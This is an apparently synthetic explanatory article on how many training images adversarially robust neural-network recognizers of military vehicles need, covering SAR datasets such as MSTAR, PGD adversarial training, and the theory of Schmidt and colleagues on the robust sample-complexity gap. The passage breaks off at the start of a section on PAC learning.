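# How much data adversarially robust target recognition needs, and what to do when images are scarce

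## Few images per vehicle class, and what robustness asks of a recognizer

Automatic target recognition uses software to find objects of military interest in sensor images and classify them, for example as a T-72 tank or a supply truck. The images may come from an ordinary camera, an infrared camera or synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms a picture from radar echoes collected along a flight path, so it works at night and through cloud. Over the past decade or so, neural networks have come to do most of the classification. They learn from labeled images, meaning images for which a person has recorded the correct class.

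Someone who knows a neural network's inner workings can compute a small change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the network name the wrong vehicle. A network that withstands such changes is adversarially robust. Training a robust network usually takes more labeled images than training an ordinary one, but military vehicle classes often have a few hundred images or fewer.

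*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical design of a radar recognizer to Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center, in 1993. A prescreening stage discards ground that plainly holds no target. A discrimination stage then rejects false alarms caused by natural clutter, and a classification stage identifies whatever is left. Most robustness experiments on radar images start at classification, where the network receives a small cut-out of one vehicle and picks a class from a fixed list.

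### Why labeled images are scarce

US Special Operations Command wants its drones to recognize objects in daylight and infrared imagery. In a notice of June 2, 2026, officials wrote that cost and access constrain manual image collection, and that it cannot capture rare events, contested environments or "classified threat signatures", according to DefenseScoop's *SOCOM seeks ‘self-service’ synthetic data generation platform to boost drones’ computer vision* (2026). A signature is the characteristic appearance of an object to a sensor. The command is looking for software that makes artificial images instead. In its problem statement, *Synthetic Data Generation for Computer Vision (CV) Model Development*, it asks vendors to compare the price of artificial images with the price of real ones in the same volume and diversity.

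The U.S. Army also expects to need recognizers for radars that are still in development, so it cannot yet collect images with them. In *AI Based ATR (ABA) Technologies for Radar* (2025), it asked industry for ways to add high-fidelity artificial radar images to its limited real ones. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, call collecting and labeling enough images impossible in a defense context, because the target tanks or ships, or the radar, may not be available.

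A laboratory that has the vehicles must still stage the scene. In 2022 Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory put tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and armored personnel carriers on five areas of its range around Salisbury Plain. Its specialists drove the "threat" vehicles among ordinary ones while five companies recorded them, sometimes when they were hidden by camouflage and obscurants, according to the UK government's *Dstl hosts pioneering trial to aid AI target recognition*. A larger trial at Portland Harbour involved around 200 scientists, military personnel, industry representatives and foreign partners, along with naval vessels, ground vehicles and aircraft. The recording took five days, according to the UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* (2025).

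Radar images of vehicles are harder to collect than camera images because someone has to fly the radar. To build *ATRNet-STAR*, the largest public set of such images, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) flew a drone along the sides of regular polygons around each scene, with each side giving one viewing direction. A view every 5 degrees requires a 72-sided polygon, which the drone has to repeat at a different height or distance for each angle at which the radar looks down. Outside the city scene, the team settled for a view every 30 degrees, citing operating cost. The project took nearly two years, even though the vehicles were civilian and the team could place them where it liked.

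Fein-Ashley, Ye and colleagues (2023) observe in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Classifiers for SAR Automatic Target Recognition* that owners seldom release radar datasets because the data are sensitive and hard to acquire.

The one large exception to this scarcity is Ukraine's collection of battlefield images. On August 24, 2026, Ukraine agreed to give Britain access to Avengers AI Labs, a platform built around millions of these images, according to The Record's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026). The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology* lists tanks, artillery and air defense systems among the objects in them. A month later, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to 12 British defense firms could train models on the data, provided it never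 left Ukraine's protected system. For those firms, daylight and infrared images of vehicles fighting in Ukraine are no longer scarce. Images remain about as scarce as before for everyone else, and for anyone who needs radar images or a vehicle that has not appeared on that front.

### Standard error and robust error

Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct class and $f_\theta$ for a network whose adjustable numbers, its parameters, are $\theta$. Let $D$ be the distribution of images and classes that the network will meet in use. Its standard error is the probability of a wrong answer on an unaltered image:

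$$R_{\text{std}}(\theta)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f_\theta(x)\neq y\big].$$

Robust error brings in an attacker, who may add an alteration $\delta$ to the image before the network receives it. The attacker chooses $\delta$ from a permitted set $S$, and the network fails on an image if any permitted alteration fools it:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(\theta)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\text{there is a }\delta\in S\text{ with }f_\theta(x+\delta)\neq y\big].$$

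The usual permitted set is $S=\{\delta:\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}$, which means that no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. Image files commonly store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each pixel up or down by at most eight steps, about 3 percent of the full range. Each change is small, but the attacker chooses it separately for each of the 7,744 pixels in an 88 by 88 radar cut-out.

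Standard accuracy and robust accuracy are one minus these errors. Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, because leaving the image unchanged is always a permitted alteration. Intuitively, robustness requires more data because the recognizer has to be right throughout a small box around every image, in thousands of dimensions, rather than only at the image itself.

Testers can't try every allowed alteration to an image, so they run an attack that searches for a harmful one and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. The search can miss harmful alterations, especially if it is weak, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure.

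Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *FACTUAL*, trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on unaltered radar images of military vehicles only. It correctly classified 99.6 percent of unaltered test images but only 44.5 percent of attacked ones.

### Adversarial training and one PGD step

The most common defense is to train on attacked images. Ordinary training lowers a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst permitted alteration of each image:

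$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the alteration within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer adjusts the parameters to lower the average of those worst losses. In practice $D$ is unknown, so the average is taken over the training images. If there are few of them, the network can learn to resist every attack on those images and still fail on new images.

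The inner maximum has no exact solution for a network of useful size. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs toward a higher loss in short steps (the "descent" in the name is a convention; here the search goes up). One step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the loss, and the sign function keeps only that direction. Each pixel then moves by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any pixel that exceeds the perturbation budget back to the budget's limit.

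If a pixel has brightness 100, the budget is 8, the step is 2 and the gradient keeps pointing toward brighter, the pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would carry it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. At other pixels, the gradient may change sign as neighboring pixels change, which is why several short steps find more damaging alterations than a single long one. The single long step, of size $\varepsilon$, is an older attack called the fast gradient sign method. Wang and colleagues' formula for PGD in *FACTUAL* also uses $\varepsilon$ as the step size, though most implementations use a separate, smaller $\alpha$.

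In *FACTUAL*, Wang and colleagues limit perturbations to 8/255 and run PGD for up to seven steps. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so seven-step adversarial training takes roughly eight times as much gradient computation as ordinary training on the same images. The extra computation is tolerable with a few thousand small radar cut-outs, and the shortage of images is the harder limit.

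### What a pixel budget leaves out

The radar and its processor usually sit aboard an aircraft, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, makes it hard for an outsider to add a computed pattern to the image. An enemy who wants to hide a tank from the radar can instead change the tank itself. In the On-Target Scatterer Attack, which *FACTUAL* uses alongside PGD, the attacker attaches specially designed reflectors to the vehicle. In simulation, the attack places three reflectors, keeps them within the part of the image that the vehicle occupies, and adjusts them over ten rounds.

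A pixel budget of 8/255 allows coordinated changes to thousands of pixels of bare grass, which no crew could arrange. But it rules out a bright new reflection at one spot, because a strong reflector can change a few pixels by far more than 8/255.

Ordinary changes to a vehicle can also exceed the budget, even when no one intends to deceive. The best-known vehicle images were made with radar at a wavelength of about 3 centimeters, where the position of a small hatch matters. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes checking surfaces on that scale so that the simulated echoes would agree with the measured ones. A rotated turret or a missing fuel barrel is a much bigger change than a hatch. Zhou and colleagues list articulation, camouflage and occlusion among the conditions that recognizers still handle badly, and a budget in pixels describes none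 of them.

The brightness scale of radar images adds a complication that photographs mostly lack. Camus and colleagues used a "quarter power magnitude" scale, which compresses the enormous range of echo strengths into 256 levels. If brightness is proportional to the fourth root of the echo's magnitude, raising a mid-gray pixel by 8/255 represents an echo about 28 percent stronger. The same increase in a pixel at a tenth of full brightness represents an echo nearly three times as strong. The same pixel budget therefore allows much larger proportional changes in echo strength in dark areas than in bright ones.

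The pixel budget is still useful. It defines a worst case that two laboratories can compute in the same way, and a network that fails under pixel changes of 3 percent has learned to recognize tanks by fragile features. But robust accuracy at 8/255 measures a mathematical property, and only experiments on each type of attack can show whether it predicts resistance to netting, decoys or bolted-on reflectors.

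### The public image sets, in images and in vehicles

Most published work on recognizing military vehicles in radar images uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a 1990s collection released by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Liu and colleagues estimate that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on it. A May 2025 conference paper, *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures*, also describes earlier work as centered on MSTAR and its offshoot SAMPLE. The same MSTAR images circulate in several versions, which is one reason sample sizes in this literature are hard to compare.

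| Version | Training images | Test images | Distinct vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, usual ten classes | 2,747 | 2,425 | 10 |
| MSTAR with vehicle variants | 3,671 | 3,203 | 14 |
| MSTAR as cropped for *FACTUAL* | 27,000 | 2,425 | 10 |
| SAMPLE, measured and simulated pairs | 806 | 539 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR | 194,324 in all | (several splits) | 40 types |

The training images in MSTAR were taken by a radar looking down at 17 degrees below the horizontal, and the test images at 15 degrees. *Causal SAR ATR with Limited Data via Dual Invariance* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2023) lists between 232 and 299 training images per class in the usual version of the dataset. It also lists only one vehicle serial number per class, so "BMP2" means the infantry fighting vehicle with serial number 9563, and "T72" means the tank with serial number 132.

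The 2,747 training images show ten vehicles. The radar recorded each vehicle from all around, at steps of a little over one degree. Neighboring views are less alike in radar than in photographs because, as Zhou and colleagues note, even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. A network can therefore learn something from the extra views about how tank 132 looks from every side. But it can't learn from them how tank 132 differs from the other T-72s a recognizer will encounter in the field, which may have different side skirts or a gun pointing elsewhere.

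The version with variants is slightly better because it adds two vehicles to the BMP2 class and two to the T72 class. These four vehicles account for the 924 additional training images, about 231 each. Eight of the ten classes still contain only one vehicle.

The test images do not solve the problem, because they show the same vehicles again. Camus and colleagues point out that MSTAR's training and test images show the same vehicles in the same configuration, at the same positions on the ground, and from almost identical directions around the vehicle. The ground behind each vehicle is also the same, so a network can score well by recognizing the patch of grass. Liu and colleagues report accuracies near 99 percent on the standard MSTAR test and treat the benchmark as saturated. Such a score shows only that a network can recognize ten particular vehicles, on ground it has already seen, from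 an angle two degrees lower. Robust accuracy on the same test has the same limitation, because an attack has to push the image away from everything the network associates with the class, which on MSTAR includes the grass. The usual error bars are also too narrow because the images are so closely related.

The SAMPLE dataset pairs measured MSTAR images with simulated ones, computed from 3D models of the same vehicles and matched to the originals with unusual care. Survey tables list 2,690 images, or 1,345 pairs. In the split that Camus and colleagues describe, the training pairs come from depression angles of 14 to 16 degrees and the test pairs from 17. All the pairs have azimuths between 10 and 80 degrees, so none shows a vehicle from straight ahead or directly behind. Each class has about 80 training pairs, all of one vehicle. Only part of the collection is public; US government employees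 and contractors can get the rest.

The 27,000 training images in *FACTUAL*, and in the benchmark by Fein-Ashley and colleagues, come from only about 2,700 originals. Wang and colleagues, following an earlier recipe, cut random patches of 88 by 88 pixels from originals of 128 by 128. They made about 2,700 patches for each of ten classes, or roughly ten per original. A patch of that size fits into an original at 1,681 different positions, so the same recipe could turn 2,747 images into 4.6 million without any new views of a vehicle. Training on shifted copies is legitimate and helps teach a network that position does not matter. *FACTUAL* then adds two attacked copies of every patch, one altered by PGD and one by the reflector attack, for a training set of 81,000. When estimating how much data robust training needs, that experiment should still be counted as ten vehicles and some 2,700 views.

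ATRNet-STAR is an enlargement, but a smaller one than its total of 194,324 images implies, because it includes each view of a vehicle several times. In the sandstone scene, for example, 40 vehicle types seen at 4 depression angles from 12 directions give 1,920 views. The radar recorded each view in two frequency bands and four polarizations (orientations of the transmitted and received waves), and the published set includes each recording in two coordinate systems. That makes 16 images per view, or the 30,720 images that the paper lists for the scene. The different bands and polarizations add some new information about how a vehicle reflects, but the two coordinate systems show the same echoes on different axes. Dividing the image counts for all five scenes in this way, with one band for the city, gives roughly 17,000 views, not far above the 14,557 images in the full MSTAR release.

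The images are more varied. They show forty vehicle types instead of ten, in city streets, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil instead of grass. The vehicles sit off-center and are sometimes partly behind trees or in the shadow of a building. Methods that did well on older sets did badly on this set's harder splits, where the scene or viewing angle changed between training and test. The set can help a network learn what vehicles in general look like in radar images, but all forty types are civilian, so it has no examples of military targets such as the T-72.

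There are even fewer public datasets of infrared and visible images. DSIAC, a US defense information center, provides a database of mid-wave infrared and visible imagery on request. It shows people, civilian vehicles and foreign military vehicles at various ranges and angles. The Ukrainian collection is much larger, but its size calls for the same caution about counting. Its five million frames come from video, and a drone that circles one tank for a minute at 30 frames per second produces 1,800 frames of the same tank.

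## Estimating how many more images robust training needs

The best-known estimate of the extra data comes from a theoretical model. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) invented two classes of images simple enough that they could calculate how many examples a learner needs with and without an attacker. In this model, a single example can be enough for ordinary recognition, but robust recognition needs a number that grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

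### Two classes made of signal and noise

An image in the model is a list of $d$ pixel values, which may be negative (think of brightness relative to mid-gray). There are two classes, $+1$ and $-1$. The average image of class $+1$ is $\theta^\star$, and the average image of class $-1$ is its exact negative. Each example is the average image of its class plus independent Gaussian noise in every pixel:

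$$x=y\,\theta^\star+\sigma g,\qquad y\in\{-1,+1\},\quad g\sim\mathcal N(0,I_d).$$

The vector $\theta^\star$ has length $\sqrt d$, so the class signal in a typical pixel has size 1. The noise $\sigma$ may be much larger than 1, in which case a single pixel carries almost no information about the class and the recognizer has to combine the weak signals from all the pixels.

The learner flips the sign of the training images from class $-1$ and averages everything:

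$$w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

The classifier multiplies each pixel of a new image by the matching entry of $w$, sums the products and outputs $+1$ if the sum is positive. The weights $w$ equal the true pattern $\theta^\star$ plus leftover noise with variance $\sigma^2/n$ in each pixel.

For a new image of class $+1$, the sum is about $d$ on average, and its standard deviation is $\sigma\|w\|$, where $\|w\|$ is about $\sqrt{d(1+\sigma^2/n)}$. Dividing one by the other gives the margin, the number of standard deviations between the average sum and a wrong answer:

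$$m\approx\frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}}.$$

A margin of 2.33 means a standard error of 1 percent. With one example and noise well above 1, the margin is roughly $\sqrt d/\sigma^2$, so one example is enough as long as $\sigma^2$ is at most some constant times $\sqrt d$, or equivalently $\sigma\le c\,d^{1/4}$. This is the condition in Schmidt and colleagues' theorem on standard error.

### What the attacker subtracts

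An attacker who may move each pixel by $\varepsilon$ does the most damage by moving every pixel against the sign of its weight. That lowers the sum by $\varepsilon$ times the total size of the weights, which is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\|w\|$. In standard deviations, the attacker subtracts at most $\varepsilon\sqrt d/\sigma$ from the margin. Some margin is sure to survive if

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}}>\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt d}{\sigma},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n>\frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{1-\varepsilon^2}.$$

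At the highest noise level that still allows learning from one example, $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt d$, and $n$ has to grow like $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough to reduce the robust error to 1 percent for budgets $\varepsilon$ up to $1/4$. For budgets below $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$, one example is still enough.

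The difference comes from the noise left in the weights. On an unaltered image, this noise is multiplied by unrelated noise in the pixels, and the products mostly cancel. An attacker shifts every pixel in the direction set by its weight, including the many pixels whose weight is almost entirely noise, so the effects add up. Only averaging over more examples removes this noise from the weights.

The condition $n>\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(1-\varepsilon^2)$ does not depend on the number of pixels. If images get larger at a fixed noise level, robust recognition needs the same number of training images, while ordinary recognition needs fewer because there are more hints to add up. The $\sqrt d$ gap arises mainly because ordinary recognition gets so easy in high dimensions.

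### One shift that defeats every learner

Averaging is a crude way to learn, so a cleverer algorithm might need fewer examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that it can't save much. If

$$n\le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d},$$

then every learning algorithm, with any amount of computing power, has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$. A program that always answers "class $+1$" has a robust error of $\tfrac12$. The number of examples that suffices and the number that is necessary therefore differ only by a constant and a factor of $\log d$.

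The proof treats the true pattern as unknown. Suppose nature draws $\theta^\star$ at random, each pixel from a standard normal distribution, and shows the learner $n$ examples. Everything the learner can then infer about $\theta^\star$ is a Gaussian distribution centered on a shrunken average,

$$\mu'=\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\bar z,$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of the sign-flipped examples. As far as the learner can tell, the next image of class $+1$ will come from a cloud centered on $\mu'$, and the next image of class $-1$ from a cloud of the same shape centered on $-\mu'$. The attacker subtracts $\mu'$ from every image of class $+1$ and adds it to every image of class $-1$. Both clouds are now centered on zero, and they are identical. However the classifier divides up the space of images, its error rates on the two classes add up to one, so it is wrong half the time.

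The attacker may make this shift only if no pixel of $\mu'$ exceeds the budget. A typical pixel of $\mu'$ has size $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, and the largest of $d$ such pixels is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times as large. The shift almost certainly stays within the budget when $n\le\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(8\log d)$, and substituting $\sigma^2\propto\sqrt d$ gives the theorem.

The attacker needs the training images for this, but not the network. The same shift works on every image of a class and against every network trained on that set. This is a risk if the training images are public, as MSTAR's are.

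Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons a learner might need fewer images than the theorem implies. Real images may have less noise relative to their signal than the theorem assumes. The learner may also know something about the pattern in advance, which could help because the bound holds on average over all possible patterns, not for each one. A convolutional network already has a little such knowledge built in. For a T-72, it might also come from images of other tanks or from a 3D model, though nobody has estimated how much either would lower the bound.

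### The numbers for a 128 by 128 image

An MSTAR image has 128 by 128 pixels, so $d=16{,}384$ and $\sqrt d=128$. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, rescale the model so that $n_0$ labeled examples give a standard error of at most one third, by setting $\sigma^2=\sqrt{n_0d}$. (Their purpose is to show that unlabeled images can supply most of the additional data.) A robust error of at most 0.1 percent then takes

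$$n=n_0\cdot4\varepsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n_0}}$$

labeled examples. With $n_0=1$ and $\varepsilon=1/4$, this is $4\times\tfrac1{16}\times128=32$. Robust recognition takes 32 labeled examples and ordinary recognition takes one.

Carmon and colleagues also give exact error formulas for classifiers of this kind, so we can check what happens at this image size. The table applies them to a pattern with a signal of exactly 1 in every pixel and noise of $\sigma=11.3$, for a typical draw of the training examples.

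| Labeled examples | Margin before the attack | Margin after the attack | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.26 | 16% | 90% |
| 4 | 1.97 | −0.29 | 2.4% | 61% |
| 8 | 2.74 | 0.49 | 0.3% | 31% |
| 16 | 3.77 | 1.51 | under 0.01% | 6.5% |
| 32 | 5.06 | 2.79 | under 0.0001% | 0.3% |

The attacker takes off about 2.26 standard deviations in every row. More examples help by raising the margin that the attacker starts from.

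The 32-to-1 figure compares a strict robust target with a very loose standard one. If both targets are 0.3 percent error, standard recognition needs 8 examples and robust recognition needs 32, a ratio of only four. In a less noisy version, with $\sigma$ around 7.4, one example gives 1 percent error on the standard task, and seven give 1 percent robust error. The ratio also shrinks as the standard task gets harder. For $n_0=10$, the formula gives about 101 examples, or ten times as many.

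The constants are another reason not to take the 32 literally. The formula guarantees a robust error of 0.1 percent once $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ is "large enough", but no threshold is stated, and 32 examples give 0.3 percent at this image size. Schmidt and colleagues use a constant of 64 where Carmon and colleagues use 4, which would mean 512 examples for the same image and budget. But their version also assumes noise no higher than $d^{1/4}/32$, or 0.35 here, and with so little noise a single example would be robust. The lower bound is 0.1 of an example for a 128 by 128 image, so it doesn't rule out learning from any number of examples. At this budget, an image would need nearly four million pixels before the theorem ruled out learning from one example. The table shows how many examples averaging needs at MSTAR's image size, and a better algorithm could conceivably need fewer.

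The budget is also in different units from the 8/255 of most experiments. In the model, $\varepsilon$ is relative to the class signal in each pixel. For 8/255 to equal $\varepsilon=1/4$, the average images of two vehicles would have to differ by 64 brightness levels at a typical pixel. The noise of 11.3 would then be about 360 levels, but an 8-bit scale has only 256. Even with the most noise that scale can hold, the signal could be at most about 11 levels. A budget of 8 levels would be over 70 percent of that signal, and the formula covers only budgets below half the signal. So no ordinary 8-bit image matches the worked example with a budget of 8/255. The example illustrates how the requirement scales, but it can't forecast how many images a particular sensor needs.

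### When the gap closes and when it comes back

Later theorists have mostly studied which features of the data cause the gap. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveys this work. It describes a result by Dan and colleagues, who measure difficulty by the signal-to-noise ratio that remains after the worst permitted alteration. The number of examples needed for the best robust classifier is inversely proportional to that ratio. The survey also cites Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who studied linear classifiers and found a gap proportional to the number of dimensions when the budget is similar to the distance between classes, but no gap when the budget is much smaller.

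*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) also proves a $\sqrt d$ increase, but under quite different conditions. It studies a simplified transformer that receives its labeled examples together with the image to classify, without further training. The noise in each pixel is about as large as the signal, which is far less noise than in the table, but the attacker's budget is large enough to cancel nearly all of the signal. To get within a fixed distance of the best possible error, the network needs one example without an attacker and on the order of $\sqrt d$ with one. It needs more under attack because so little signal remains that even small errors in the learned pattern cancel it.

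For vehicles, this suggests that the number of extra images depends on which classes the recognizer must tell apart. Separating a tank from a truck at a small budget may take hardly any more images, but separating two armored vehicles that differ in a few faint reflections could take many more at the same budget. This is an inference from the theory, and Xiong and colleagues warn that most of the theory rests on synthetic distributions much simpler than real data.

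Uneven class sizes are a further complication. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that a 2023 analysis of Gaussian classes found that imbalance can prevent any single classifier from minimizing both standard and robust error. A target set with 300 images of a common truck and 40 of a rare launcher has this kind of imbalance, although the proportions the recognizer meets in use may differ.

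### Black-and-white images, and whether radar images resemble them

Schmidt and colleagues built a second model, the Bernoulli model, in which the gap disappears. Every pixel is either $-1$ (black) or $+1$ (white). The two classes have fixed, opposite patterns of black and white, and each pixel matches the pattern of its class with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$. For a 128 by 128 image, one example guarantees a standard error of 1 percent if $\tau$ is about 0.11, so each pixel matches its pattern only 61 percent of the time.

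A linear classifier, which only weights and sums the pixels, still needs on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples to be robust at the relevant budgets. Beyond a budget of $3\tau$, or 0.33 in this example, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, no matter how many examples it is trained on.

Thresholding the image first solves this problem. It sets every pixel above zero to $+1$ and every other pixel to $-1$. An attacker with a budget below 1 can change a pixel's value but not its sign, so thresholding restores the original image exactly. The classifier learned from one example is then as accurate under attack as it is without one.

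Radar images look a little like this, with a few bright scatterers on a dark background. If thresholding worked on them, it would be a very easy way to reduce the number of training images needed. No published experiment appears to have tried it on radar images of vehicles, so we have to judge whether it would work from the properties of the pixels.

Thresholding removes an attack only if few pixels lie within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold. The ground in a radar image contains random backscatter, as *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024) notes, and vehicles have weak reflections as well as strong ones. The usual brightness scale brings more pixels near the threshold by compressing differences in echo strength. On the quarter-power scale that Camus and colleagues used, an echo a hundred times stronger than the ground appears only about three times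 as bright, so many pixels are middle gray, and a small perturbation can move them across the threshold. Before this compression the image is closer to black and white, but the same $\varepsilon$ then corresponds to a different physical change.

Classifiers also use the dark ground around the vehicle. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) altered the backgrounds of MSTAR training images. One classifier trained on them scored 99.86 percent on test images with the same alteration and 82.18 percent on clean ones. It had learned from faint patterns spread over many background pixels, and such patterns resemble the Gaussian model much more than the Bernoulli one.

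Radar images of vehicles probably lie between the two models, and nearer the Gaussian one on the usual brightness scale. A laboratory can check its own data in a few minutes by choosing a threshold and counting the pixels within 8 levels of it. Thresholding is worth trying if those pixels make up a percent or two of the image, but probably not if they make up a quarter. Thresholding also discards differences in brightness that may separate similar vehicles, and it does not protect against reflectors bolted to the hull.

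### Training on smaller and smaller sets

Schmidt and colleagues also measured the gap on real images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street, with more than 600,000 training images). From each set they drew random subsets with equal numbers of images per class, each larger subset containing the smaller ones. They trained convolutional networks on each subset using PGD attacks with several budgets, then tested every network against a 20-step PGD attack. For each subset size they kept the best result across all training budgets and network sizes, to measure what the data allowed rather than how one network performed.

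On all three sets, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. The difference is clearest on SVHN, which has enough images for both accuracies to level off. Standard accuracy stopped rising at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did.

A network trained adversarially on the full CIFAR-10 training set classified about 87 percent of unaltered test images correctly but only 47 percent of attacked ones. On attacked versions of its own training images, its accuracy was about 50 points higher, so it had enough capacity to be robust, but its robustness did not generalize to new images. The 47 percent was the best published result at the time, but Carmon and colleagues passed 60 percent a year later by using additional unlabeled photographs.

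MNIST was much easier, with robust accuracy of about 90 percent and little difference between training and test images. Its digits are almost pure black and white, so Schmidt and colleagues replaced the network's first layer with fixed thresholding filters. The network then needed significantly fewer images to become robust. At a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the filters alone brought it close to the best robustness then known. On CIFAR-10 the same filters made no significant difference. The results on real data matched the two models rather well, which is the best reason to take such simple models seriously.

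These curves can't show whether a network trained on a small subset stays fragile because the subset contains too little information or because the training method fails to use it. Only the Gaussian theorem separates these two causes, and it applies only to Gaussian data.

### More images without adversarial training

In the Gaussian model, the averaging rule becomes robust once it has enough examples, even without training on attacked images. Neural networks don't behave this way. Carmon and colleagues used ordinary training on CIFAR-10 plus half a million additional photographs, and their network reached 96.4 percent standard accuracy but zero accuracy under attacks of 8/255.

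In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied a far wider range of training set sizes. They compared 36 existing image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered test photographs with geometric masks, color changes, pasted objects, corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions. The attack success rate was the share of images a model classified correctly before the alteration that it got wrong afterward.

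Across the 36 models, the success rate was about 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data. But the models trained on more data also tended to be bigger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data went with a drop of only 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for a tenfold increase in model size. From 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the combined fit gives a drop of about 2 points from data alone, while the fit on data only gives 13 or 14. Both estimates are uncertain because there are only 36 models and the two factors are correlated.

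The choice of images seems to have mattered more than their number. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3 percent after training on 142 million curated images. SigLIP models came close with about 155 times as many.

This study can't confirm or refute the $\sqrt d$ gap. Its attackers knew nothing about the models and made visible changes with no size limit, so their success rates are weak evidence of how the models would handle the worst change within a size limit. The study's trend also can't be extended down to a vehicle set like MSTAR, because the smallest training set in the comparison is over 400 times the size of MSTAR's 2,747 training images. For target recognition, the study is mainly useful as a warning not to expect a large pretrained network to be robust just because it has seen billions of photographs.

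### The missing curve for vehicles

No published curve appears to show robust accuracy against training-set size for military vehicles, in radar, infrared or visible images. *ARMOR* (2026), which designs robust radar recognizers together with the hardware that runs them, reports that most earlier work on robustness in this field concerns network architectures or training algorithms. The experiments typically keep the training set fixed.

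A laboratory can use Schmidt and colleagues' method to measure how accuracy changes with the number of training images in its own data. With MSTAR, it could take nested subsets of 25, 50, 100 and 200 images per class and train one network ordinarily and one adversarially on each. If ordinary training reaches 80 percent standard accuracy at 25 images and adversarial training reaches 80 percent robust accuracy at 200, robustness takes eight times as many images at that level. This ratio is more useful than any constant from the theory because it reflects the actual noise, perturbation budget and network. If robust accuracy is still rising at the full set while standard accuracy has flattened, as happened on SVHN, more images of the same kind will probably help.

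Every subset of MSTAR shows the same ten vehicles, so this curve doesn't measure the benefit of adding another vehicle of the same class. The version with variants has three T-72s and three BMP-2s, which is enough for a small test. One network could train on about 230 images of one T-72 and another on about 115 images of each of two, with the third T-72 kept for testing. The BMP-2s would be split the same way. If the network trained on two vehicles per class were clearly more robust on the third, the next flight should record a new vehicle before more angles of an old one.

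## Whether a better learning procedure can lower the requirement

Adversarial training uses all the training images to produce one network. A different procedure trains many robust classifiers on random parts of the training set and takes a vote among their predictions. In August and September 2026, theorists proved that, in the worst case, this procedure needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary recognition. But even for a very simple recognizer of 128 by 128 images, the result guarantees nothing with fewer than about a million examples, so it can't lower the number of images that a vehicle laboratory should plan for. It is still a reason to try voting, which nobody appears to have tested properly on neural networks.

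### Guarantees for any distribution of images

The proofs belong to the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A PAC guarantee gives the number of training examples a learner needs to reach an error of at most $\eta$ with probability at least $1-\beta$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$, at least 95 percent of training sets would produce a recognizer that misclassifies at most 10 percent of new images. That number of examples must be enough for every possible distribution of images, provided the training images are drawn independently from the distribution the recognizer will meet in use.

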